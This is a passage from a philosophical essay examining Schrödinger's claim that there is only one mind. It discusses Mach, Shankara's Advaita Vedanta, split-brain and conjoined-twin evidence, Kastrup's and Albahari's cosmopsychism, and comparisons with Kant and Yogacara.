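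In the magic show, everyone sees an elephant in the same place because one magician recites one spell over one piece of wood. In the Yogacara theory, the storehouse consciousness takes the place of the spell, and each mind-stream has its own, so the analogy makes agreement between minds look easier to explain than it is. Garfield's later reading allows for a single piece of wood that everyone is looking at, which could explain the agreement, but only by bringing back something outside all of their minds.

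## Schrödinger on why science leaves the mind out of its picture

Erwin Schrödinger also rejected the division between subject and object, which Yogacara philosophers thought was an illusion produced by the mind, but he did so after asking how scientists come to describe the world as they do. His main argument is in the third chapter of *Mind and Matter*. He argues that scientists inherited from the ancient Greeks both the assumption that we can understand nature and the habit of leaving ourselves out of the nature we are trying to understand, which he calls objectivation. Some reviewers of an earlier book thought he was recommending this habit, so he explains that he is only describing what scientists do.

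### How the mind drops out

Schrödinger's account of objectivation runs roughly as follows:

1. I build a picture of the world out of my sensations, perceptions and memories.
2. Nature is too complicated to master as a whole, so I simplify it by leaving myself out. I take the position of an onlooker, and what remains becomes an objective world.
3. This world contains my own body and the bodies of other people.
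4. I have good reason to believe that other people's bodies go with conscious minds. I have no direct access to those minds, so I treat them as part of the objective world.
5. I am the same kind of being as other people, so I conclude that my mind is part of the objective world too.
6. I have now put my mind back into a picture that I made by leaving it out.

We rarely notice that we have left ourselves out, because we can find our own bodies in the picture. Most people think of the conscious person as being inside the head, an inch or two behind the eyes. Schrödinger regards this as only a useful symbol. He imagines two friends parting for a long time. A physiologist could trace the signals from one friend's eye through millions of nerve cells to a trembling hand and to the glands that produce tears. Schrödinger thinks nobody will find the grief along this route, however far physiology advances,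 although the friend certainly feels it.

### The two contradictions

Schrödinger says that putting the mind back into the picture leads to contradictions, and he names two. The first is our surprise that the scientific world is "colourless, cold, mute". Colour, warmth and sound are sensations, so they disappear from the picture along with the person who has them. He recalls how the astronomer Arthur Eddington compared the familiar desk on which he rested his arms with the physicist's desk, which is almost entirely empty space. The gaps between its particles are at least 100,000 times the size of the particles.

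The other contradiction arises from the search for the place where mind acts on matter. The physiologist Charles Sherrington looked for it in *Man on his Nature* (1940) and concluded that the mind by itself cannot move a finger. Schrödinger thinks the search had to fail, because Sherrington was looking for the mind in a picture of the world that people had made by leaving it out. Yet we feel responsible for what we do, and we praise and punish one another for it. Schrödinger calls this conflict a "horrible antinomy" and says that scientists could resolve it only by rebuilding science, and he thinks they should attempt this with care.

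Strictly speaking, neither of these is a contradiction. A description that leaves out colour doesn't deny that there are colours. A contradiction arises only if someone also claims that the description is complete and that the mind is something further inside the body. Physicalists avoid it by holding that the friend's grief consists in the activity of nerve cells, so the physiologist has nothing further to find. Schrödinger's example shows that observing nerve cells is very different from feeling grief, but it doesn't show that the grief is something other than their activity.

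### Mach's elements

Schrödinger's remedy is to stop treating mind and world as two things. He holds that the same elements make up both, which is why he says the world is given to him only once. When someone looks at a tree, the green they see belongs to both the world and their mind.

Schrödinger took this idea largely from Ernst Mach, whose neutral monism he had known since his youth. *Schrödinger's Doctrine of Identity* (Latten, 2025) quotes him recalling that in 1918 he expected to become a professor of physics at Czernowitz. He had immersed himself in Spinoza, Schopenhauer, Mach and others, and planned to lecture on physics and spend the rest of his time on philosophy. But Austria lost the city after the First World War, and he had to stick to physics.

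In *The Analysis of Sensations*, Mach describes a white ball that turns yellow under a sodium lamp and red under a lithium lamp. Someone who studies these changes is doing physics. But the ball also turns yellow for a person who has taken santonin, an old remedy for worms, and anyone who presses one eye to the side sees two balls. Someone who studies these effects is investigating sensation. Mach thinks the yellow is the same in both cases, as with the green of a leaf.

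Mach once heard people seriously discuss how the perception of a large tree could fit inside a man's little head. He answered that the head and the tree appear side by side in the same field of experience, so the perception isn't in the head. This also suggests why Sherrington could not find a place where mind acts on matter, since there is no border between them if both consist of the same elements.

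But Mach and Schrödinger disagreed about the self. For Mach, a self is only a group of elements that hold together more firmly than the elements around them, and we mark it off for practical purposes. He warned that anyone who treats the self as a real unity must either suppose there are unknowable things outside it or include the whole world in it, other people as well. Mach found the second option hard to take seriously, but Schrödinger accepted something very like it, since he believed there is only one mind.

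Schrödinger nevertheless thought that Mach had come as close as possible to the teaching of the Upanishads without stating it. Latten suggests that the two views are compatible if Mach's elements describe the world as we perceive it and the single mind is what the world ultimately is. Latten admits this is a charitable reading. It makes Schrödinger consistent, but only by adding the kind of ultimate reality Mach wanted to do without.

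Mach's and Schrödinger's elements also seem to differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only a minute fraction of Mach's elements are sensations, so a table in an empty room could consist of elements that nobody senses. Schrödinger's examples, which Latten quotes, are all mental: sense perceptions, memory images, imagination and thought. In *Mind and Matter* he also writes that the mind built the outside world "out of its own stuff". If everything consists of elements like these, Schrödinger is a metaphysical idealist rather than a neutral monist, and he can't use Mach's unsensed elements to explain how the table continues to exist when the room is empty.

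### "What Is Real?"

Schrödinger returned to the subject in "What Is Real?", the later of the two essays in *My View of the World*. The title of its first chapter refers to his "reasons for abandoning the dualism" of mind and matter. He held that logic could prove neither dualism nor his own view, though dualists may think theirs sober and his mystical. Latten notes that Schrödinger called materialism mystical and metaphysical too. These points remove an apparent advantage of dualism, but they aren't evidence that it is false.

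Dualists can also argue that a separate material world would explain why people agree about what is around them. In *Two grounds for astonishment*, the last chapter of the essay, Schrödinger describes how we discover this agreement. Each person's consciousness is completely closed to everyone else, but as children learn a common language by imitating the speech around them, they find that part of their experience has much the same structure as other people's. We call this part external. Schrödinger takes the statement that we all live in the same world as shorthand for this similarity between our experiences.

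If that is all we mean by a shared world, we can talk about one without believing in matter behind our experiences. But the account explains how children find out that their experiences match other people's, not why they match. A child can learn the word "tree" from a parent only if both usually see a tree at the same time, so learning a language can't produce the match. Schrödinger himself found it astonishing that people with separate experiences come to recognise a common world, which they can do only because their experiences match.

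### His reply to Bohr, Heisenberg and Born

Schrödinger did not derive his view of mind from quantum mechanics. In the foreword to *My View of the World*, he expects readers to complain that he says nothing about wave mechanics or indeterminacy, and to ask why he doesn't write about what he knows. He also rejected a well-known argument about the observer in quantum physics, which he attributed to Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and others. As he presents it, the argument is:

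1. We can observe an object only by interacting with it physically, even if we only bounce light off it.
2. This disturbs the object, and we can neither ignore the disturbance nor work out exactly what it does.
3. Each observation therefore makes some of our earlier knowledge of the object out of date, so we can never describe the object completely.
4. The object has no existence independent of the observer, and the boundary between subject and object has broken down.

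In *Science and Humanism*, Schrödinger (1952) uses the card game whist to show that the last step doesn't follow from the others. At the start, a player sees only 13 of the 52 cards, but the other players still hold definite cards. In the same way, an object could have a complete set of properties even if nobody could know them all. He recognised that Bohr and Heisenberg meant to deny this.

The comparison has since become harder to defend. A card in a player's hand is the same whichever other cards we look at, but in the 1960s physicists and mathematicians proved that quantum objects can't in general have a full set of properties that measurement simply reveals regardless of what else is measured along with them.

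Schrödinger had three other objections. He could not believe that a deep question about subject and object depends on readings from spectroscopes and Geiger counters, though he admitted he found it hard to say why. This objection is weak, because a few pages earlier he had accepted that Einstein's physics required changes to Kant's account of space and time, and measurements may require changes to other philosophical theories too.

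Schrödinger also pointed out that the idea was old. Democritus and Protagoras taught in the fifth century BC that what we perceive depends partly on us. But he conceded that the quantum physicists had added the new claim that the observer also affects the object.

Schrödinger's best objection is that a measuring instrument is not a subject. Geiger counters and photographic plates are physical systems, and they can disturb other physical systems. For Schrödinger, the subject is whatever senses and thinks, and it is not a physical system, so it can't disturb one. Even readers who think minds can act on matter can accept the point about instruments, because a Geiger counter in a locked room interacts with particles whether or not anyone reads it.

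This objection assumes a distinction between subject and object, which Schrödinger says he accepts only for the sake of argument. In his view, physicists can't have broken down the barrier between them, because there never was one. Latten observes that Schrödinger could have welcomed Bohr's conclusion as support for his own. But saying that the barrier broke down in quantum physics would suggest that it still exists everywhere else.

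Mohrhoff (2024) argues, against Schrödinger, that quantum mechanics does not let us take the position of an onlooker, because the properties of a quantum object depend on the experiment it is part of. By itself, this shows only that the properties depend on the apparatus. Mohrhoff brings in a person who thinks and perceives by adding Bohr's claim that we can use our concepts only as far as our senses reach. That claim limits what we can describe, and someone could accept it without believing that objects depend on minds to exist.

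### Whether a picture without mind shows that the world is mind

A photographer doesn't usually appear in her own pictures of hills because she is behind the camera. Her absence doesn't show that the hills are made of her. Likewise, the absence of colour and grief from the physicist's picture may show only that physicists describe part of what there is.

Schrödinger's view of scientific models strengthens this objection. In *Science and Humanism*, he says that our models of atoms, which we use to predict what we will observe, can be adequate but probably can't be true or false. If he is right, we can't learn what the world is made of by noticing what a model leaves out. He also says that particles are pure shape and that it is pointless to look for a material that has the shape. This makes it harder for him to argue, as a realist idealist might, that physicists describe only a structure and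 that experience must be the thing that has this structure.

The best reply is that Schrödinger's case depends on where the picture comes from, not on what is missing from it. We can compare a photograph with the hills it shows, but nobody can compare their whole picture of the world with something outside all experience, because every check would be another experience. We already know that experience exists, whereas matter behind it would be an extra assumption that no observation could confirm. We also don't need that assumption to explain why the mind is missing from the picture, since the mind made the picture by leaving itself out.

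But our evidence for something can differ in kind from the thing itself. Astronomers know distant galaxies only through light and other signals, and galaxies are not made of signals. Schrödinger could answer that the galaxies and the signals belong to the same picture, so the example doesn't show anything about what lies outside it. That is fair, but it shows only that observation alone can't settle the matter. We often believe in things we can't observe because they explain what we can, and a physical table would explain why thousands of views of it fit together. So Schrödinger gives good reason not to treat the absence of mind from physics as evidence that mind is unreal, but he doesn't show that everything else is mental.

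Mach thought that scientists should accept the connections among the elements as they find them, without immediately wanting to explain why those connections exist. Schrödinger wanted to go further and explain how so many conscious selves could share only one world, which led him to claim that there is only one mind.

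## Schrödinger's claim that there is only one mind

In *Mind and Matter*, Schrödinger argues for a single mind as the solution to what he calls the arithmetical paradox. There seem to be a great many conscious selves, yet the world they construct from their experiences is only one. The paradox runs roughly as follows:

1. The world is something that conscious selves construct from their experience.
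2. Each conscious self is identical with the picture of the world it constructs, which is why nobody finds it as an object inside that picture.
3. There are many conscious selves.
4. There should therefore be many worlds.
5. But there is only one world.

Schrödinger sees two ways out. Leibniz gave up the last step by treating every monad as a world to itself, and he then needed a pre-established harmony to make the monads agree. The alternative is to give up the third step and say that the many selves are really one mind. Schrödinger admits that both look "rather lunatic" to Western scientists, but he prefers the second.

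Realists about matter have a third option because they reject the argument's first step. A thousand people can each have their own picture of one mountain. Schrödinger doesn't list this option because he thinks experience gives us no sign of a world besides our representation of it. His argument for one mind is therefore only as strong as his argument against matter behind experience, and his account of how science leaves out the mind does not rule out such matter.

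Someone who believes that the world consists of experience can still believe that there are many minds. Schrödinger himself says that private consciousnesses partly overlap, and that the region common to all of them is what we call the real world. This is no more paradoxical than three circles overlapping in one region. In Yetter-Chappell's theory, two people's minds similarly include parts of one daffodil. But in *My View of the World*, Schrödinger says that each person's consciousness is completely closed to everyone else. If that is true, people have similar experiences but no experience in common, and the overlap he describes in *Mind and Matter* can't exist. The paradox depends on the claim that minds are closed, which contradicts his description of the shared world.

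### How one mind would explain agreement

If two people see lightning set a tree on fire, someone who believes there is only one mind doesn't have to explain how two minds came to have matching experiences. The explanatory objection also changes, because Schrödinger doesn't have to introduce an unfamiliar greater mind. He thinks everyone already knows the one mind first-hand as their own.

Schrödinger's claim removes the need to coordinate separate minds, but it doesn't explain why the one mind's experiences are coherent. Experiences don't fit together just because they belong to one mind. A person's dream on Monday rarely fits their dream on Tuesday, and a novelist can give a character blue eyes in one chapter and brown eyes in another.

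Schrödinger did try to connect the one mind with the laws of nature. Latten describes a diary entry of 10 March 1944 that argues as follows:

1. My body works as a pure mechanism that obeys the laws of nature.
2. I know from direct experience that I direct its movements.
3. I, in the widest sense of the word, am therefore the one who directs the motions of atoms according to those laws.

The "widest sense" covers every conscious being who has ever said or felt "I". Schrödinger adds that what is subjectively my will may be objectively the law of nature. But the first two steps concern only one body. Both would be true if my willing were a lawful process in my brain, and neither suggests that I direct the atoms in the sun. The argument also doesn't explain why nature has these laws rather than others.

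### From the Upanishads to Schrödinger

Schrödinger called his view the doctrine of identity and attributed it to the Upanishads, Sanskrit texts, the oldest of which date from around the eighth century BCE. According to this doctrine, all selves are one, and this self (*atman*) is the same as ultimate reality (*brahman*). In a 1941 diary entry, he wrote that even if this wasn't true, it was certainly the nearest thing to the truth. According to Latten, the philosopher Michel Bitbol reports that Schrödinger half-jokingly called the formula "Atman equals Brahman" the second Schrödinger equation.

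The Upanishads don't teach this as plainly as Schrödinger supposed. Latten shows that he read them in the same way as Shankara, an eighth-century CE Indian philosopher whose school, Advaita Vedanta, holds that *brahman* alone is ultimately real. Other schools read the same texts differently. Dvaita Vedanta, for example, teaches that the individual self and *brahman* are completely distinct.

Latten traces how Shankara's reading of the Upanishads reached Schrödinger. In 1657, the Mughal prince Dara Shukoh commissioned a Persian translation of the Upanishads, and the translators included parts of Shankara's commentary. Abraham Anquetil-Duperron translated the Persian into Latin in 1801, and Schopenhauer reportedly read the Latin version every night. Schrödinger discovered the doctrine through Schopenhauer in 1918. In a notebook that probably dates from about then, his list of reading on Indian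 thought has only one book under "Brahmanism", by Paul Deussen, who admired Schopenhauer and also favoured Shankara. In 1960 Schrödinger still recommended Deussen's translations as the best in German.

This history weakens one argument for the doctrine, though it doesn't show that the doctrine is false. Schrödinger was impressed that mystics who knew nothing of one another had agreed so closely, and he cited Aldous Huxley's anthology *The Perennial Philosophy* as evidence. The Upanishads are a less clear example of this agreement than he believed, because he read them through a commentator who already held the doctrine.

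Shankara also shaped how Schrödinger thought about the apparent multitude of selves. In Shankara's best-known comparison, someone mistakes a rope for a snake. The snake frightens them, so it is real enough for everyday purposes, but ultimately only the rope exists. Schrödinger likewise regarded the plurality of minds as *maya*, an appearance that hides a single reality.

Bitbol thinks Schrödinger combined this with the Buddhist teaching that there is no self, partly because Schrödinger held that the personal self does not last. Latten disagrees. In a diary entry of April 1944, Schrödinger gives the word "I" two meanings, a passing one and one in which "I am It". Shankara had made the same distinction by calling the individual soul a reflection of the universal self. Latten's reading is simpler, since Schrödinger plainly believed in a universal self, which Buddhists reject along with the personal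 one. But Latten allows that Buddhist books may have strengthened Schrödinger's doubts about the personal self, so he and Bitbol disagree more about the source of Schrödinger's views than about their content.

The diaries also show that the doctrine comforted him. When his dog Burschi died in 1946, he wrote that animals are eternal, as we are. In *Mind and Matter* he calls the one mind indestructible because for it the time is always now, and he concedes that here he is talking religion and not science.

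### "Never experienced in the plural"

Schrödinger thinks experience supports one mind over Leibniz's many, because "consciousness is never experienced in the plural, only in the singular". He concedes that it sounds like a tautology to say that nobody has ever had two consciousnesses at once. This observation barely supports the claim that there is only one mind, because if there were eight billion separate minds, each would still experience only one consciousness.

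He therefore looks for cases in which we would expect to find several minds in one person, if that were possible. In "split personality", he says, the two persons alternate and know nothing of each other. A dreamer supplies the words of every character in the dream but is only ever one of them, and may wait anxiously to hear what another will say. A human body contains a vast number of cells, each living its own life, yet nobody feels like more than one person.

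Evidence could count against this claim, so it is not a tautology. But it concerns how many minds one person has. Someone could accept that no person has more than one mind and still think there are as many minds as people.

### Sherrington's flicker experiment

Schrödinger's most detailed evidence comes from the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who had tried and failed to find the place where mind acts on matter. A distant landscape looks much the same through the left eye, the right eye or both. The simplest explanation would be that both eyes send their signals to one centre in the brain, just as the buttons at Schrödinger's front door and in his wife's bedroom both rang the kitchen bell.

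Sherrington tested this idea with a flashing light, which looks steady if the flashes come fast enough. Suppose this happens at 60 flashes a second when both eyes see every flash. Sherrington then alternated the flashes between the left and right eyes, so that each eye received only 30 a second. If both eyes sent their signals to one place, that place would still receive 60 a second and the light would look steady. But people saw it flicker, and the flicker stopped only when each eye received 60 flashes a second.

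Sherrington concluded that each eye has something like its own sub-brain, which produces a nearly complete perception. He also concluded that the two perceptions combine in the mind rather than through any structure in the brain. Schrödinger saw this as a case where we would expect two minds but find one.

When investigators repeated the experiment decades later, they found that alternating the flashes between the eyes had a larger effect than Sherrington had reported. It lowered the rate at which the light became steady by about 10%. In Schrödinger's example, that would mean about 54 flashes per eye instead of 60, whereas 30 would be enough if the eyes simply pooled their flashes. So the eyes do affect each other, contrary to Sherrington's conclusion, though he was right that they don't simply pool their flashes.

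His conclusion about the mind has held up less well. Within a few years of Schrödinger's book, physiologists had found many cells in the visual cortex that respond to both eyes, so the signals do meet in the brain. People could still see flicker after the signals met if each eye's pathway had already registered the flashes separately. Later experiments also show that people detect faint flicker better with two eyes than with one. *Binocular integration of chromatic and luminance signals* reports that people needed about 1.49 times as much contrast to detect a disc flickering four times a second with one eye as with both. Earlier studies found ratios between 1.4 and 2.0, according to *Effect of monocular sensitivity on binocular summation of luminance-modulated flicker*. *Different rules for binocular combination of luminance flicker in cortical and subcortical pathways* reports measurements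 of the brain's electrical activity and of pupil size, which suggest that different nerve pathways combine the two eyes' signals in different ways. The pupil adjusts without anyone's awareness, so at least some of this combining does not require a mind.

### Split brains and joined heads

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. From the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested people who had had this operation. Each half of the brain receives visual information from the opposite side of the point a person is looking at, and in most people the left half controls speech. When the experimenters flashed a word on the left, so that it reached only the right half, patients often said they had seen nothing. Yet they could use their left hand, which the right half controls, to pick out the object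 the word named.

This looks like the plurality that Schrödinger said never occurs, with one consciousness that speaks and another that can only point. But in 2017 the Dutch psychologist Yair Pinto and his colleagues reported evidence against this from two patients who had had their corpus callosum completely cut. Both could report whether and where a shape had appeared anywhere in view, either aloud or with either hand. But they couldn't tell whether a shape on the left matched one on the right. Pinto concluded that these patients have one consciousness with divided perception. Others suspect that the two halves of the brain exchange simple information through the remaining connections, or that one half picks up cues from what the other half makes the body do.

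Very few fibres may be enough to prevent the split. Brain scans published in 2025 showed that the two halves of the brain still worked together almost normally in a patient who had kept only about a centimetre of the corpus callosum, at the back.

Twins with joined heads raise the opposite possibility, that two people might share an experience. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, have a bridge of tissue between their thalami, structures deep in the brain through which most sensory signals pass. Their family and doctors say that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels. Tatiana dislikes ketchup, and their family noticed her trying to scrape the taste off her own tongue while Krista, who likes it, was eating some. The evidence comes mostly from such reports rather than controlled experiments, so how much they share is uncertain.

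None of these people has reported experiencing two consciousnesses at once, but nobody could, since a report can express only what the person giving it is aware of. The cases are better evidence about what experience depends on. Cutting fibres within one head makes it harder to combine two sights, and tissue that joins two heads seems to let a taste pass between them. If experiences combine only where nerves connect, we have an ordinary explanation of why most people's experiences are separate. Believers in one mind have to explain why a mind that includes everyone is divided exactly where nerves end.

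### Why I do not feel your pain

The hardest objection to Schrödinger starts from the simple fact that people don't feel one another's pain:

1. If you and I are both the one mind, then I am you.
2. If I am you, I have every experience that you have.
3. You have a toothache, and I don't feel it.
4. You and I are therefore not the same mind.

Schrödinger would reply that we only appear to be two. He quotes a thirteenth-century Persian mystic, Aziz Nasafi, who compared spirit to a single light that shines through each creature as through a window. But a lamp behind two windows lights both rooms, so the comparison doesn't explain why only one of two people feels a toothache. The example of the rope mistaken for a snake doesn't help either. We can separate what the rope is from how it looks, but we can't separate what a toothache is from how it feels. If it seems to me in every way that I have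 no toothache, it is hard to see what could make it true that I have one.

All cosmic idealists must explain how one mind could constitute many, which Chalmers calls the constitution problem. He gives an argument that one mind couldn't do this. We seem able to conceive of a cosmic mind that has all its experiences while no other subjects exist. If that is possible, the cosmic mind could exist without our minds, so our minds can't simply consist in it.

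This argument doesn't apply to Schrödinger's view, because he thinks there are no other subjects for the cosmic mind to constitute. Chalmers calls views of this kind identity cosmopsychism. They imply that I am having your toothache now, along with everyone else's experiences, and am unaware of nearly all of them. Chalmers finds this view coherent and worth taking seriously, but thinks its defenders have to explain why a view that looks so obviously false is true.

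Other philosophers accept a cosmic mind without identifying us with it. Philip Goff thinks it contains our minds as parts. To explain how, he supposes that it also has unknown non-mental properties, so his view is no longer idealism. Petersen (2021), in *Non-Constitutive Cosmopsychism*, proposes a model in which the cosmic consciousness does not constitute individual subjects. Itay Shani argues that it is coherent to ground many finite subjects in one cosmic consciousness. If he is right, the problem is to find a good account of how this works, and Bernardo Kastrup has offered the most detailed one.

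### Kastrup's answer from dissociation

In dissociative identity disorder, one person has several centres of self-awareness, which psychiatrists call alters. Kastrup (2019), in *Analytic Idealism*, suggests that the universe is one consciousness with a condition like this and that we are among its alters. His explanation runs as follows:

1. In an undivided mind, any experience can lead to any other through a chain of associations, as when a feeling brings back a memory and the memory prompts a thought.
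2. Dissociation breaks these chains, so that a group of experiences can no longer call up the rest.
3. Every living organism is what one such group within the universal consciousness looks like from outside.
4. The thoughts of the universal consciousness surround each alter and press on its boundary, and the alter experiences this as perception of a physical world.
5. All alters have the same thoughts around them, so their perceptions agree.

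On this account, I don't feel your toothache because no chain of associations leads from my experiences to yours. Kastrup compares the toothache to an entry that is still in a database but that no search will find, because the index leaves it out.

Kastrup cites two studies of dissociative identity disorder as evidence. In 2015, doctors described a German woman who had some alters that said they were blind. When a blind alter was in control, recordings showed that the brain activity normally associated with sight was missing, even though her eyes were open. The activity returned when a sighted alter took over. In a 2014 study, brain scans of patients with the disorder differed from scans of actors pretending to have it. Kastrup takes these findings to show that dissociation has an outward appearance. He thinks that, in the same way, a living body is what our own dissociation looks like from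 outside.

These studies suggest that dissociation is real and can be severe. But the blind and sighted alters took turns, while you and I are conscious at the same time. Kastrup therefore needs alters that are conscious simultaneously, and he cites the psychologist Morton Prince's "Miss Beauchamp" case, in which one personality apparently stayed active while another dealt with the world. If so, Schrödinger was wrong to claim, in his argument for one mind, that split personalities only alternate. Kastrup's explanation of how everyone could be one mind depends on that claim being false.

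It is also unclear whether Kastrup is still describing one mind in Schrödinger's sense. He writes that different alters are different subjects, although they are all made of the same consciousness. On this view, I don't feel your toothache because I am not you. But he has to explain how one subject can become several. If there is only one subject, as Chalmers assumes when he discusses the theory, then I am that subject and I have your toothache too. A missing index entry would explain why I can't remember or report the pain, but not why I don't feel it.

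Chalmers adds that the universe is very unlike a patient with a divided mind, and that it is hard to find anything in it that corresponds to the thinking that breaks up in such a patient. The theory also makes our normal state a kind of illness, in which we know almost nothing of our own consciousness. He thinks that we may sometimes experience more than we can report, but the theory would require this on an enormous scale.

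Goff objects that Kastrup never explains how dissociation occurs. Kastrup (2020), in *The irony of Philip Goff's arguments*, replies that Goff relies on unexplained laws when he says that tiny minds combine into larger ones. That may be a fair complaint about Goff, but it doesn't explain dissociation. In a human patient, one brain supports all the alters, and trauma usually helps cause them. Kastrup can't appeal to a brain behind the universal consciousness, because he thinks brains are only what dissociation looks like.

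The Hogan twins are also a problem for Kastrup. He says the boundary of an alter looks like the boundary of a living body, where sensation and direct control end. The twins have one continuous skin and joined brains, but different tastes and opinions. Kastrup can say they are two organisms that grew together, but he would then have to find the boundary between them inside the shared tissue, where sensation apparently doesn't stop.

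### Albahari's consciousness without a subject

The Australian philosopher Miri Albahari thinks these problems arise because people give the cosmic consciousness a point of view. She points out in *Is Universal Consciousness Fit for Ground?* that a cosmic subject would have to share parts of its perspective with simpler subjects, which is hard to make sense of. Like Schrödinger, she draws on Advaita Vedanta and on Huxley's anthology. But in her view, Perennial Idealism, the consciousness that grounds the world belongs to nobody. It has no perspective, no location in space or time, and no sensations.

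Subjects arise from this consciousness, each with its own perspective. The objects a subject perceives are the appearances of other subjects. Albahari compares the arrangement to a honeycomb, in which the walls of each cell are the outsides of its neighbours. She counts atoms and neurons as subjects, as well as people, so a table in an empty room still exists as many subjects that appear to one another. Each subject has stable dispositions to appear to others, and to perceive them, in particular ways, and Albahari uses these dispositions to explain why the world is regular.

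Albahari can therefore explain why I don't feel your toothache. On her view, it exists within your perspective, and no larger perspective contains both yours and mine. But this gives up Schrödinger's explanation of agreement. If there are many subjects, something has to make their dispositions fit together, so that I see the front of the table when you see the back, and Albahari has not yet said what that is.

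Albahari (2019), in *Perennial Idealism*, regards a different problem as the most serious. It is hard to see how a ground with no divisions or limits could give rise to many subjects. If the subjects are real in their own right, a boundary separates them from the ground, so the ground has a limit after all. If they aren't real, only the ground exists, and it is false that anyone has a toothache. She proposes to solve the problem by rethinking what it means for one thing to ground another, drawing on later Advaita writers. *Can Consciousness Have Blind Spots?* (2024), which defends the rival cosmopsychism of the Indian philosopher Sri Aurobindo, objects that her view still tends to eliminate individual consciousness. This objection is serious because people usually turn to idealism because they are sure that experiences exist.

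### Schrödinger's view and the four facts

Schrödinger's theory was meant to explain why observers agree, and he has less to explain than someone who believes in many separate minds. He still can't say why the one mind's experiences fit together as views of a single table. Kastrup can, because he adds a world of thoughts around the alters that exists whether or not any of them perceives it. But those thoughts explain the agreement in the same way the physical table would, and they need the same structure.

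Neither Schrödinger nor Kastrup explains why nature is regular. In his diary, Schrödinger treats the laws of nature as an expression of one's own will in the widest sense, but nobody could deduce from this that water freezes at 0°C. Kastrup wants to apply the mathematics of physics to the universal consciousness. That would give him the same predictions as physics, but it would not explain the laws any further than physics does.

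Schrödinger can say more about why the world resists our will. In a dream, another character may refuse what the dreamer begs for, though both come from one mind. In the same way, the one mind might deal Schwitzgebel the ten of diamonds while Schwitzgebel, one of its characters, hopes for the queen of clubs. Kastrup similarly argues that each alter's will is cut off from the rest of consciousness and so can't change the laws of nature. Both replies depend on a division within the one mind, but Schrödinger thinks this division is only apparent.

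Schrödinger's view is weakest at explaining how things persist when no one perceives them. He asks whether a world that lasted for millions of years before there were brains would have been anything at all. He finds it ridiculous that the mind should have appeared only late in the world's history, as a by-product of an organ that helps some animals to survive. He compares the mind to Dürer, who painted a crowd in heaven and on earth and included himself as a small figure at the side. Just as the artist existed before the figure, the one mind could have contemplated the Earth before any animal did, and could contemplate an empty room now. But then it has experiences that no person or animal has. We don't know these experiences at first hand, as we do our own, so Schrödinger can no longer say that the mind that keeps the room in existence is one we already know.

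## Where the three positions contradict one another

Kant, the Yogacara philosophers and Schrödinger all think that the world we perceive depends on minds in some way. They disagree about nearly everything else:

| | Kant | Yogacara | Schrödinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many minds are there? | Many, as far as experience can tell us | Many mind-streams | One |
| Is there a lasting self? | We can't know | No | Yes, and it is the same self in everyone |
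| Does anything non-mental exist? | Things in themselves exist, but we can't know whether they are mental | No | No |
| What makes experiences agree? | Shared forms of experience and an unknown source of sensations | Similar seeds and direct influence between minds | All experiences belong to one mind |

The Yogacara column gives the idealist reading of the *Twenty Verses* and the *Cheng weishi lun*. No one can consistently accept all three positions. If there is only one mind, as Schrödinger holds, Vasubandhu's butcher and sheep can't be two mind-streams. If Kant is right about the limits of knowledge, neither Vasubandhu nor Schrödinger can know what he claims to know.

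### The thing in itself

In the preface to the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant argues that we must at least be able to think of things in themselves. Otherwise, he says, we would reach the absurd conclusion that there is an appearance without anything that appears.

Macbeth sees a dagger that isn't there. Kant can reply that something must still produce the hallucination, such as Macbeth's fevered brain. This is a good reason to think that experience has some basis, but not that the basis is anything other than mind. Vasubandhu agrees that experiences need a basis and finds it in seeds within the mind.

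Kant would not accept seeds as an answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks even introspection shows us only how we appear to ourselves. Nobody has introspected a seed, so Vasubandhu can't know that the hidden causes of experience are mental, just as a materialist can't know that they are material. Vasubandhu's best reply is that we already know there are minds, so it is simpler to assume nothing else. That may make seeds a reasonable hypothesis, but it doesn't give us knowledge of them in Kant's sense.

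On Jonathan Gold's reading, Yogacara accepts a reality that words can't describe. This resembles Kant's thing in itself, but buddhas are said to know it, whereas Kant thinks no human being could. Yogacara also doesn't use it to explain where sensations come from.

Schrödinger calls the thing in itself a "sublime, but empty" idea. He thinks we arrive at it only because we first separate subject from object. Everything we perceive then belongs to the subject's side, leaving on the object's side only something about which we can never say anything. He adds that even if there is an external world, we can't tell whether a feature shared by all our perceptions comes from our minds or from the things, though it would be most natural to say that it comes from the things.

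This last objection is good, but it concerns Kant's claim that space and time come from us. Someone who accepts the objection could still believe in things in themselves and add that they are in space.

It is also unclear why an empty idea should be false. A woman who finds her window broken may know only that something broke it. Her idea of the cause is almost empty, but there was a cause. Kant is in a weaker position, because she knows from experience that windows don't break by themselves, and he can't apply what we learn from experience to things in themselves. Schrödinger is therefore right that Kant can say very little about things in themselves, but this doesn't show that there are none.

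Schrödinger seems to need something similar himself. The idea he values most in Kant is that "this one thing – mind or world" may be able to appear in ways that we can't grasp and that don't involve space or time. He thinks this leaves room for religious belief, because the question of what comes after death has no meaning where there is no time. But if one thing can appear in several ways, it isn't identical with any of its appearances, and we know nothing of it beyond the one appearance we have. Schrödinger can say that it is mind and therefore familiar, but all our experiences occur in time, so a timeless mind is also unfamiliar to us.

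### The self

Schrödinger and the Buddhists agree that the personal self doesn't last, but only Schrödinger believes in a universal self. Kant thinks we can't settle the matter.

Schrödinger supports his claim that there is only one consciousness by observing that nobody ever experiences consciousness in the plural. Kant's position undermines this argument. For Kant, the "I" is singular in every thought because a thought needs one subject to hold it together, so its being singular doesn't show how many subjects there are.

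Shankara, whose reading of the Upanishads Schrödinger adopted, had better arguments for a lasting self. He gives them in his commentary on the *Brahma Sutras*, a collection of short statements that summarise the philosophy of the Upanishads. He argues that if I remember seeing a pot, I must be the person who saw it, since nobody remembers what someone else experienced.

A Buddhist can reply that today's perceiver is only similar to yesterday's. *Samkara's Arguments Against the Buddhist* (Ingalls, 1954) attributes two answers to Shankara. The first is that a single perceiver must be aware of two things even to judge that they are alike. The second is that we sometimes doubt whether a pot is the one we saw before, but never doubt whether we are the one who saw it. Ingalls compared Shankara's commentary with the next oldest surviving one, by his critic Bhaskara, to find out which arguments both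 men had inherited. This argument is missing from Bhaskara's commentary, and Ingalls concludes that it was Shankara's own.

Neither answer proves that a self lasts. One moment of awareness could include both a memory of yesterday's pot and the sight of today's, which is enough to compare them. And in Kant's example of a series of substances that each pass their memories to the next, a later substance could be certain that it had seen the pot yesterday when an earlier one had.

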